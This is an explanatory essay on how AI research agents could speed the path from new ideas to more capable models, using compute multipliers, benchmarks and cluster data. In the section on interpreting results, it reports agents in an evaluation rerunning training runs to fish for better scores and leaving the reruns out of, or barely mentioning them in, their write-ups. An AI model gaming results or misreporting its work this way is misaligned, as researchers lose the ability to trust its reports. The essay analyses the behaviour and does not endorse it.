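# How automating AI research would change the path from an idea to a more capable model

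## Why a new idea in AI seldom produces a sudden jump

AI companies make their models more capable by training with more compute (computing power, counted in operations performed or in chips in use) and by using compute more efficiently. Efficiency gains come from ideas, such as a change to the structure of the neural network, cleaner training text, a new training procedure, or a way to keep the chips busier. Work on data matters more than the word "idea" suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in a series of small training runs. They found that over those years better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

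The public record shows few sudden jumps in AI capability, even though some ideas are very valuable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's test results into a single capability score. Between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, the record score rose from 144.6 to 158.6 in eight steps, the largest of which was 2.8 points. The margin of uncertainty around most of the scores is three to six points wide, so no release in that year stands clearly apart from the one before it. The steps are small partly because frequent releases divide the same total gain into smaller increments, but mostly because of what happens to an idea before it improves a leading model.

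### What an idea is worth

The usual measure of an idea is its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. With a multiplier of 2, for example, a score on a coding test that used to cost $10 million in training costs $5 million. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives this example in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He writes that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and once in a while a very large one of about 10. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) cites these sizes as context for its own experiments, in which three well-known improvements to a scaled-down version of GPT-2, an early language model, together gave a multiplier of about 3.5.

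Multipliers compound, at least when the ideas do not overlap. Effective compute is the result:

effective compute = training compute × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

where each m is the multiplier of one idea in use. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows with invented numbers how a company might measure it. The company trains a leading model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. From the performance curve of its 2025 methods, it works out that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. The new methods are therefore worth a factor of a little over 3. In 2025 terms the newer model has ten times the effective compute of the older one, although the company spent only three times the operations.

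Small improvements compound, so about thirteen ideas of size 1.2 equal one of size 10. A company that regularly finds small ones will therefore improve fairly steadily whether or not it finds a large one. Nobody outside the companies knows the total rate of improvement well. Amodei guessed about 4x a year for the start of 2025. A later essay from Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

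An idea's multiplier can also change with scale, and many ideas help more in large training runs than in small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ operations to 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. Another of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, a way of saving memory inside the model. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits did not show until models grew. Other ideas become less useful at scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". So a company that has run one small test knows rather little about how much an idea will help in a large training run.

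### The path from first test to copied method

Reasoning training is the method behind models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave the company's researchers confidence they could scale the method up. He and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to take in what the results meant, but so far they had only a promising research result, and no product had changed. Most ideas that get this far are much less important and much less certain.

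The next step is scale-up experiments, a series of increasingly large training runs that test whether the idea still helps. A trial at one hundredth of the full size adds about 1% to the cost, and it can save the company from wasting money on the full run. Testing at several sizes also lets researchers extrapolate the trend and check whether the idea still works alongside everything else they have adopted. Experiment compute is the compute a company spends on testing ideas, as distinct from final training runs and serving users. Outsiders tend to overlook it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a cost of about $5.6 million for its model V3, a figure that drew wide attention. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives that this figure covered only the final, successful run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments.

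An idea that survives still needs a place in the compute plan. A company has a fixed number of chips at any moment, and its managers divide them between experiments, customers and the frontier run, the full-scale training run of its next leading model. Someone has to decide to include the idea in the recipe for that run, and then the run has to happen. Engineers are reluctant to change the recipe partway through such an expensive run, so an idea that misses the start will often have to wait for the next run.

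The idea-to-gain delay is the time from first having an idea to having a leading model that benefits from it. For the company that had the idea, the delay ends when the model is trained. The company releases the model later, after finishing and testing the product, and rivals then copy what they can. According to Amodei's essay, DeepSeek's R1 essentially reproduced what OpenAI had done with its reasoning model o1, and Amodei expected both American and Chinese companies to adopt the efficiency techniques in DeepSeek's V3.

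Developers can apply a new method of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, to a model that has already been through pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. DeepSeek made R1 this way from V3. A new idea about pretraining takes longer to use because developers have to pretrain a new model.

### Three frictions that spread the gain out

The first friction is that new methods spread slowly. They move between companies through papers, published models, staff who change jobs and informed guesswork, and a small version of a new method can be quick to copy. Amodei thought R1 had probably been very cheap to produce once V3 existed, because everyone was spending so little on reasoning training that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million produced huge gains. Getting the full value took longer, because companies then had to raise their spending towards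 hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

That may be why reasoning models appear in the record as a steeper trend rather than a sudden jump. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke Epoch AI's trend down by company (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024). The slope of the record score roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but the change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend shows a similar doubling only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests this could be the same improvement reaching a second company later. The more popular explanation is that by late 2025 AI coding agents were helping Anthropic's staff work faster. The data are sparse and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, so this is only suggestive evidence that improvements spread slowly between companies.

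Scale-up experiments also move at the pace of the people running them. A researcher writes the code, launches the run, tries to explain any odd results, debates them with colleagues and decides what to try next. Much of this has to happen in order, because the design of a larger test depends on the outcome of the smaller one. Chips may sit idle while a researcher sleeps, or a researcher may wait for chips, and the two kinds of delay look the same from outside.

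Chips already committed to serving customers or training a frontier model are also not available for a new discovery, however good it is. A company could interrupt a training run for a multiplier of 10, but it almost certainly would not for a multiplier of 1.2. According to Amodei, companies use the savings from a more efficient method to train a smarter model "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend". The gain therefore appears as an improvement to a model that was already planned.

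Together, these frictions can turn uneven ideas into fairly smooth progress. Researchers first try a new method at small scale, when it is often worse than the mature method it will replace. As the results improve, they give it more compute and attention. By the time it overtakes the old method, its improvement has been visible for a while, at least to insiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an idea eventually yields a 10x gain. If a company uses it cautiously in one model for a 2x gain, more fully in the next for a further 2.5x, and at full strength in a third for another 2x, the public sees three good releases in a row. Other ideas, at different stages of development, fill the gaps between those releases.

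The argument has limits. It implies that a big idea will change a trend's slope more often than it causes a sudden jump, but a change in slope still makes the earlier trend a bad guide to the future. Anyone who had extended the trend from before 2024 would have missed the effect of reasoning models. Some large ideas don't change the slope and only keep the trend going as older ideas run out, much as chipmakers have needed a succession of inventions to keep shrinking transistors. The argument also depends on ideas coming through the path at different times.

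The frictions that usually spread gains out can also bunch them together. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives a record of how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text at the end of pretraining, measured by log-perplexity, where lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to that record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the same record as showing that GPT-5.2 came out of pretraining hardly better than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, while GPT-6.2 was far ahead of both.

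One explanation for a sudden jump is that something had kept earlier ideas from reaching released models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), another pseudonymous commentator, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its researchers kept having ideas. The model known as Spud then came out around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats this explanation as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. The record also has weaknesses, since OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. If gw is right, the ideas arrived steadily, and the jump came when the backlog cleared.

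### What research agents could change

A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and interprets AI experiments with little human help. Agents are used "at scale" when a company runs enough of them, day and night, to supply most of its research labour, meaning the thinking and coding that research requires, whether people or AI systems do it. Such agents could shorten the delay for each idea, and they could also produce more ideas per month. A simple model shows why these two effects should be kept separate, though discussions of automated research often treat them as one.

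Suppose a company has n useful ideas a month, each with multiplier m, and each takes D months to reach a leading model. At month t the leading model contains the ideas that people had up to month t − D. Ideas have then multiplied the company's training compute by

m^(n(t − D))

Halving D shifts the whole capability curve earlier by D/2 months. This is a one-time gain, and the company's growth rate stays the same afterwards. Doubling n doubles the exponential growth rate, but only after D months, when the first of the extra ideas reach a leading model.

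While D is falling, older and newer ideas reach the leading model together, so for a time progress is faster than the rate of new ideas. An observer could easily mistake this for a permanent acceleration. This period would look much like the clearing of a queue that gw describes at OpenAI.

The effects can also work against each other. The number of ideas in progress is n × D, the rate at which ideas are started times how long each one takes. If a company doubles n without changing D, twice as many ideas share the same experiment compute. If chips are short, ideas wait longer for compute and D increases. More research labour therefore may not bring proportionally more progress, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still considers a compute limit plausible.

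The delay matters more than the formula suggests, because the formula holds n constant. If the company's own models do the research, each better model raises n or improves the ideas. Epoch AI describes a loop in which AI systems become smarter or more numerous, their research improves AI software, and the better software makes them smarter or more numerous again. If the loop is strong enough, it produces a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates with no growth in hardware. Every pass through the loop includes the delay D, so a company that shortens D gains on each pass instead of once.

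How much D would shrink if agents did the research depends on how much of it is people thinking, coding and deciding, and how much is training runs, which would take just as long and need chips already committed to other work.

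## Which research steps AI agents can already take over

Before an idea reaches a frontier training run, researchers repeat a cycle of proposing, coding, running, debugging, interpreting and choosing what to try next many times. Agents can shorten this cycle only at the steps they do well, and the evidence from 2026 varies widely by step.

The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how agents and people divide research work at AI companies. Agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI described almost the same division in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which announced that the company now had an automated "research intern". This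 system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Proposing an idea

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report of June 2026 that combines public benchmarks with the company's internal data. In one project, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared what they found with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. The problem has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The measure of success is

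share of the gap recovered = (score reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97%. For example, if the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the human researchers would have reached 64.6 points and the agents 79.4.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, far more than the people did, and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people can work perhaps 100 hours in a week. But agents can work in parallel, and calendar time matters more than hours worked for how soon an idea leads to a more capable model. Twenty agents would finish 800 hours of work in less than two days.

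The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The work is good evidence that agents can find ideas that raise a given score on small models, but much weaker evidence that they can find ideas worth including in a frontier training run.

Agents did far worse on InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The testers asked whether agents could come up with a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes during post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour),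 a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Each had to think of a new technique, implement it, analyse the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's brought a small one, apparently by copying methods Sol had already learned, and this was generously estimated at 35% of the gain from SDPO. But Sol's technique also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded the part of the gain that fell outside the task, the estimate fell to 15%.

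The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the human baselines are so different. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week, while InnovationEval compared its agents with a finished method that had worked well enough to be published, unlike the many that fail. Two researchers with a week and 3,000 GPU-hours might not have reached 15% either.

Testing agents on a single target method also limits what anyone can conclude. Even if agents could match half of all published training methods, they would fail half the time on a method picked at random. A second model's failure on the same target adds less evidence than a failure on a new target would, since both models may struggle with the same difficulty. Failure on all of ten different targets would be much stronger evidence. It would make a true success rate above about 26% unlikely, because at that rate agents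 would fail all ten less than 5% of the time.

A research result also becomes less useful as a test target once models have seen it in training. By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models were out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Owen and Bye tested them anyway. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several negative experiments. In a separate trial, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of them matched the original result, so these agents had trouble making the idea work even when it was available to them.

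### Writing the code

Coding is the step that agents have taken over most completely. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Many of the staff, though not all, think this code is now about as good as human-written code. The typical engineer merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up in the company's overall progress at only about 1.9x.

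The best-known outside measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR could measure with the tasks it had. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks with checkable answers for their November update, and public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on them. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

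"Half the time" is an important part of that definition. An agent that fails at half its tasks is still very useful if the failures are easy to spot, as they are when a program can check the answers. It is much less useful if a researcher has to spend a day finding out which tasks it failed.

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing all the correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4x faster than the starting version. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026.

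Engineers have already spent years speeding up the code that trains leading models, so it has much less room for improvement than the test code used here, and the result does not imply a 52x saving in the cost of training a leading model. The human figure covers one working day at most, and a person with a month would presumably get well past 4x. Even so, the task is a small version of a real research loop, and the models' performance on it rose about seventeenfold in eleven months.

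METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* plots public discoveries over time. METR found that people were discovering software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, but saw no dramatic acceleration in optimisations. If agents were making big optimisations everywhere, some should turn up in public. However, AI companies have good reasons to keep such discoveries to themselves, so the public record may miss them.

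Results also vary between kinds of coding. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on figures that OpenAI published in November about agents in its own research. The agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model to produce answers. An average over all coding tasks would not show this weakness, and a project that depends on such a task would still have to wait for a person.

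### Running experiments and fixing what breaks

Agents are already good at rerunning work that somebody else designed. In CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, agents get the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Their success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs.

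An agent can remove the delays around a training run, but it can speed up the run itself only by improving the code. If a researcher starts a run at six in the evening and it crashes at seven, the company loses a night of training. An agent that watches the run can restart it within minutes.

Anthropic reports that Claude took about two hours to debug a problem that would normally have taken an estimated two to three days. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found that an obscure debugging flag was causing the crashes. It then confirmed a fix.

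The company presumably chose a good example. It also reports a broader figure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. That rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model grades the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month. I'd be surprised if the grading and the changing mix explained the whole 50-point rise, but I'm more confident that the rate rose than I am in the exact figure.

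OpenAI's figures are more modest: its agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, Udinmwen reports. For longer tasks, the latest figures are from September, when more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. The two companies use different tasks and definitions of success, so these numbers don't show whose agents are better. The need for human help affects the delay more than the success rate does, because a task that needs a person halfway through can't finish overnight.

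### Interpreting the result

When the agents in InnovationEval failed to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of several reruns looks like an improvement even if the method does nothing. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten reruns will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level.

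In the transcripts, both models reasoned that their reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye do not claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, the researchers had to check every result themselves.

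Inside a company, mistaking a lucky result for a good idea would waste more resources than checking it would take. The idea would go on to a larger test and use experiment compute that a better idea needed. Faster agents make this problem worse unless checking also improves, because more trials produce more lucky results.

People may also be a weaker check than they appear. For *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to do a realistic statistical analysis with its coding agent. The company had randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. They were not AI researchers working on their own projects, and such researchers might argue back more. But if researchers behave at all similarly, agents already shape many interpretations that people officially make. This would shorten the human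 step but make the check less independent.

### Choosing what comes next

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in a research session. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

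The person chose badly in all 129 cases, so a score of 50% does not mean that the model's judgement equals a researcher's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers make 10 bad decisions in every 100. A model that took over all 100 would do better on about 6 of those 10. If it did worse on just one in ten of the other 90, 9 decisions would be worse, and the research would suffer overall. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the test to compare models with one another over time.

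The test is reasonable for that purpose, though small. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real but its size is uncertain. Another weakness is that the judge is a Claude model, which may favor the kind of step that other Claude models suggest.

METR's November update included tasks closer to setting a research direction. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That article summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, so METR's own verdict may have been milder. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are also improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level.

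A plausible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree.

Research judgement is the main step that remains with people. They choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. One could object that this is the most important step and that everything else is assistance. Anthropic replies that large new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Small multipliers compound, which supports that reply. But a company with hundreds of small ideas still has to decide which ones deserve a large test, and it has to decide more often when coding takes less effort.

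The more of the work that depends on human judgement, the less agents can speed it up. If people now spend 5% of their research time directing the work and agents made everything else instant, the human part of the delay would shrink twentyfold. If they spend 25%, it would shrink only fourfold. Both figures assume that directing the work would take no longer than it does now, which seems optimistic because people would have many more results to read. Anthropic expects a similar problem with code, where human review becomes the bottleneck if people can't read it as fast as Claude writes it.

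### What to ask of a new result

More results like these will appear every few months, and a reader can learn a lot by checking who set the goal. In the weak-supervision project, people supplied a problem with a clear floor and ceiling for performance and a way to score results in between. Finding such a problem is often a large part of the research. A high score on an assigned goal is good evidence that coding, running experiments and debugging will get faster, but little evidence of whether an agent would have picked a goal worth pursuing.

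Automatic scoring lets an agent try many variants, but it also rewards the agent for exploiting chance or gaps in the rules. When a person or another model does the scoring, it helps to know what the judge could see and which cases were left out. OpenAI's September charts, for example, exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, such a chart shows a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

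The last question is whether the result holds at a larger scale. An improvement that works only on a small model doesn't help a frontier training run. Some newer benchmarks test for this. *MLS-Bench* has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, and each task requires the agent to improve one component of a system and show that the gain carries over to other settings and scales. Benchmarks alone are unlikely to settle the matter. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop in July 2025 and concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that existing benchmarks and other evidence were insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. The most direct test is to run scale-up experiments on an agent's idea, but only a company with a great deal of compute can do that.

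## Whether agents could shorten scale-up experiments

Each round of scale-up experiments uses up time in three ways. People do their part, from writing the code to deciding on the next test. The job waits in a queue until enough chips are free. Then it runs. When the rounds follow one another,

total time = sum over all rounds of (human work + queueing + running time)

No AI company seems to have published how its own time divides between human work, queueing and runs, but an invented example shows why the division matters. Suppose a company tests an idea at four sizes, one after another. Each test takes five days of human work and two days of queueing, and the runs take 1, 2, 4 and 8 days, so the series takes 43 days. If agents cut the human work to one day per test, the series takes 27 days. If they also launch the three smaller tests together, those take 7 days and the last takes 11, for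 a total of 18. If the three smaller runs predict the fourth well enough to skip it, the company has its answer after 7 days.

In this example, working quickly and in parallel cuts the time by more than half, and skipping the largest test cuts the remaining time by more than half again. Agents can clearly help with speed and parallel work. Whether the largest test can be skipped depends on whether results from small runs hold at large scale, which is partly a property of neural networks regardless of who does the research.

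### Where the time goes

Records from computing clusters give some idea of how jobs queue and run. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes the workload of a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. Jobs that used 17 or more nodes (at least 136 GPUs) made up 3.3% of all jobs but took 73.3% of the GPU time. Jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the GPU time, while jobs that failed took only 0.3%, probably because most of them crashed early.

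Judging by the figure for failures, crashes seem to waste few chip-hours, so an agent that repairs runs overnight would shorten the delay without freeing many chips. The figure for cancellations is harder to interpret. Some of those runs were presumably hopeless, and stopping them sooner would have freed a lot of compute. From others, the researchers may have already learned what they wanted to know. These figures also come from only one cluster, and the mix of outcomes at a leading AI company could be quite different.

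*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that evaluation jobs, which test a trained or partly trained model, had the longest queues in the data centre it covers. These jobs are short and need few chips, but the operators gave them low priority and only spare capacity. The jobs also wasted GPU time. In one coding evaluation, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time and checking the programs that the model wrote took another 19.0%, so the GPUs were running the model for only about half of the time. An agent could move the other steps to CPUs, which is routine engineering of the kind that agents already do well.

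Agents can also make queues worse, by launching more jobs. In the simplest textbook model, where jobs arrive at random and a machine handles one at a time,

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average job length

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 80% use, the average wait is four job lengths. At 90%, it is nine. Real clusters run many jobs at once and have shorter waits, but waits still climb steeply as a cluster gets close to full. A company that let its agents launch whatever they liked could easily lose in the queue much of what it had gained in coding.

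### Getting more from each run

The simplest automated research loop is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch". *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes how an agent edits a training script, evaluates the result, and keeps or discards the change. Several copies of the agent can repeat this day and night, but each still has to wait for its own training run to finish.

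People also have to do much of the set-up only once. The system in *Athanor* (2026) lets agents do post-training research on real GPUs, with ready-made services for managing jobs, evaluating models and recording results. The agents chose the data, changed the training algorithms, tuned the settings and decided what to try next. They got their gains mostly by recombining known methods and merging one another's models. This is a limited kind of research, but scale-up experiments consist largely of it, since the idea already exists and the open question is how well it works at larger scale.

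A calculation that needs little compute can sometimes replace a training run. In *Prime Agent* (2026), agents tried out ideas before using GPU time on them, for instance by simulating a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model during training) on artificial data. One model, Kimi K3, wrote a small testing tool and used it for about ninety screening experiments and all 19 of its validated records. With its own standard software, the same model edited files directly and built no such tool. So the software around a model affects how efficiently it does research, and a company can improve that software without waiting for a better model.

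Agents can also stop weak runs early. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports that doing so made an agent's search up to 2.4 times more efficient on a single-GPU benchmark. If a company starts 100 runs and stops the worst 80 after a fifth of their planned length, it uses the compute of 36 full runs (20 + 80 × 0.2), so the same compute covers about 2.8 times as many runs. Early stopping therefore shortens queues and allows more trials, but the 20 surviving runs, including the best one, take as long as before.

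Stopping runs early is also risky because some good ideas start slowly. An agent that stops every run that is behind the current method after a few hours will discard those ideas along with the bad ones. The same problem is more serious when a company judges an idea by its performance in a small model.

### Do good ideas show up in small runs?

A scale-independent advance has about the same compute multiplier at every size of training run, so one small run is enough to measure it. A scale-dependent advance has a multiplier that changes with size, so it may look useless in a small model but help a large one greatly. Josephson argues that the largest advances in the history of language models have been scale-dependent and needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that this makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve. On this view, a company with a million agents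 and no extra chips would mostly find small improvements.

According to the essay, the test model had about 165 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The preprint it draws on, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), reports results for two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The combined gain of about 3.5x came from the smaller model, and the same three methods together gave only 1.8x on the larger one.

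| Method | Multiplier at ~50 million parameters | Multiplier at ~110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, and rotary embeddings encode word order. FlashAttention does roughly the same number of operations but uses the chip's memory better, and it cut training time on the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes. The team classed all three as scale-independent, yet layer normalisation and rotary embeddings lost a good part of their value when the model roughly doubled in size. The methods in the last two rows, which the team classed as scale-dependent, went from harmful to nearly neutral.

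Tests on two small models cannot show how any of these trends continue at larger scales. None of the runs was big enough for a large scale-dependent gain to appear, so Josephson's main claim rests on the team's survey of published work. In that survey, the team credits the transformer with a multiplier of 10 to 50 or more at scale, and scale-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

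Critics of the essay replied that small runs can reveal a useful idea even if its benefit changes with model size, as long as researchers can predict the change. They added that researchers first found the three most prominent examples in tiny runs: the transformer, mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text) and multi-query attention. Sparse attention in the table illustrates the first point. An agent would drop it after seeing only the smaller model's result, but if it compared the two sizes, it would notice that the penalty had almost vanished in the larger model and would run a third test.

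The historical point is fairly well supported. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on machines with eight 2016-era GPUs. A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 2.5 million times as much. The preprint concedes that mixture-of-experts was useful in smaller models in 2017, before anyone built the huge versions.

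Multi-query attention is a weaker example of a hidden benefit than Josephson's account suggests. It makes a trained model more efficient to run, and the original 2019 paper reported that the measured time to generate each piece of text fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The benefit was already visible in a small model, but few people had a use for it at the time. Its value at larger sizes was also easy to work out, because the method stores one shared set of intermediate results instead of one for each attention head. A model with 64 heads therefore needs about one sixty-fourth of the memory to store them. The team could not detect this benefit in its own training experiments, which measured only how quickly the model learned.

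Still, the list of successes is a biased sample. Researchers usually abandon an idea that makes small models worse before anyone tries it in a large one, so histories of successful ideas would include few that hurt small models but help large ones, even if such ideas were common. Josephson also points out that the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading company can call a test on hundreds of H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) small, although an academic group could not afford it. Tests of that size may reveal most scale-dependent advances, but they use a lot of experiment compute.

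### How much compute past ideas needed

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the most direct evidence on this. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments, including tests of variants.

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. Nine used a negligible number of operations, because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and a short test was enough to check them. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware during the test, including ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips.

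This is encouraging for a company with many agents but a fixed number of chips. The company could run many tests at the scale of GPT-2, and its agents could work on efficiency improvements using hardly any compute for experiments. Agents can also check most of these improvements automatically by confirming that the new code gives the same answer as the old code in less time.

The compute behind an innovation has been growing. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, it grew about 2.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9x to 3.4x. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3x a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would need 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. At a typical 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take about a month.

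This growth could mean that the easy ideas are running out, but it could equally mean that researchers used more compute because they had more. Barnett finds that innovations from groups with more hardware used more operations. He expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. The screening experiments above suggest that agents might be especially good at saving compute in these ways.

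The totals leave out two large uses of compute. Barnett could count only the experiments that the papers reported, so failed attempts and early explorations are missing. He also counted only the initial research, not the work of proving an innovation at scale, which often takes much more compute than discovering it. His figures are therefore much better evidence of how much compute a company needs to find an idea than of how much it needs to become confident enough to put the idea into a frontier run.

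### Gains that grow with the size of the run

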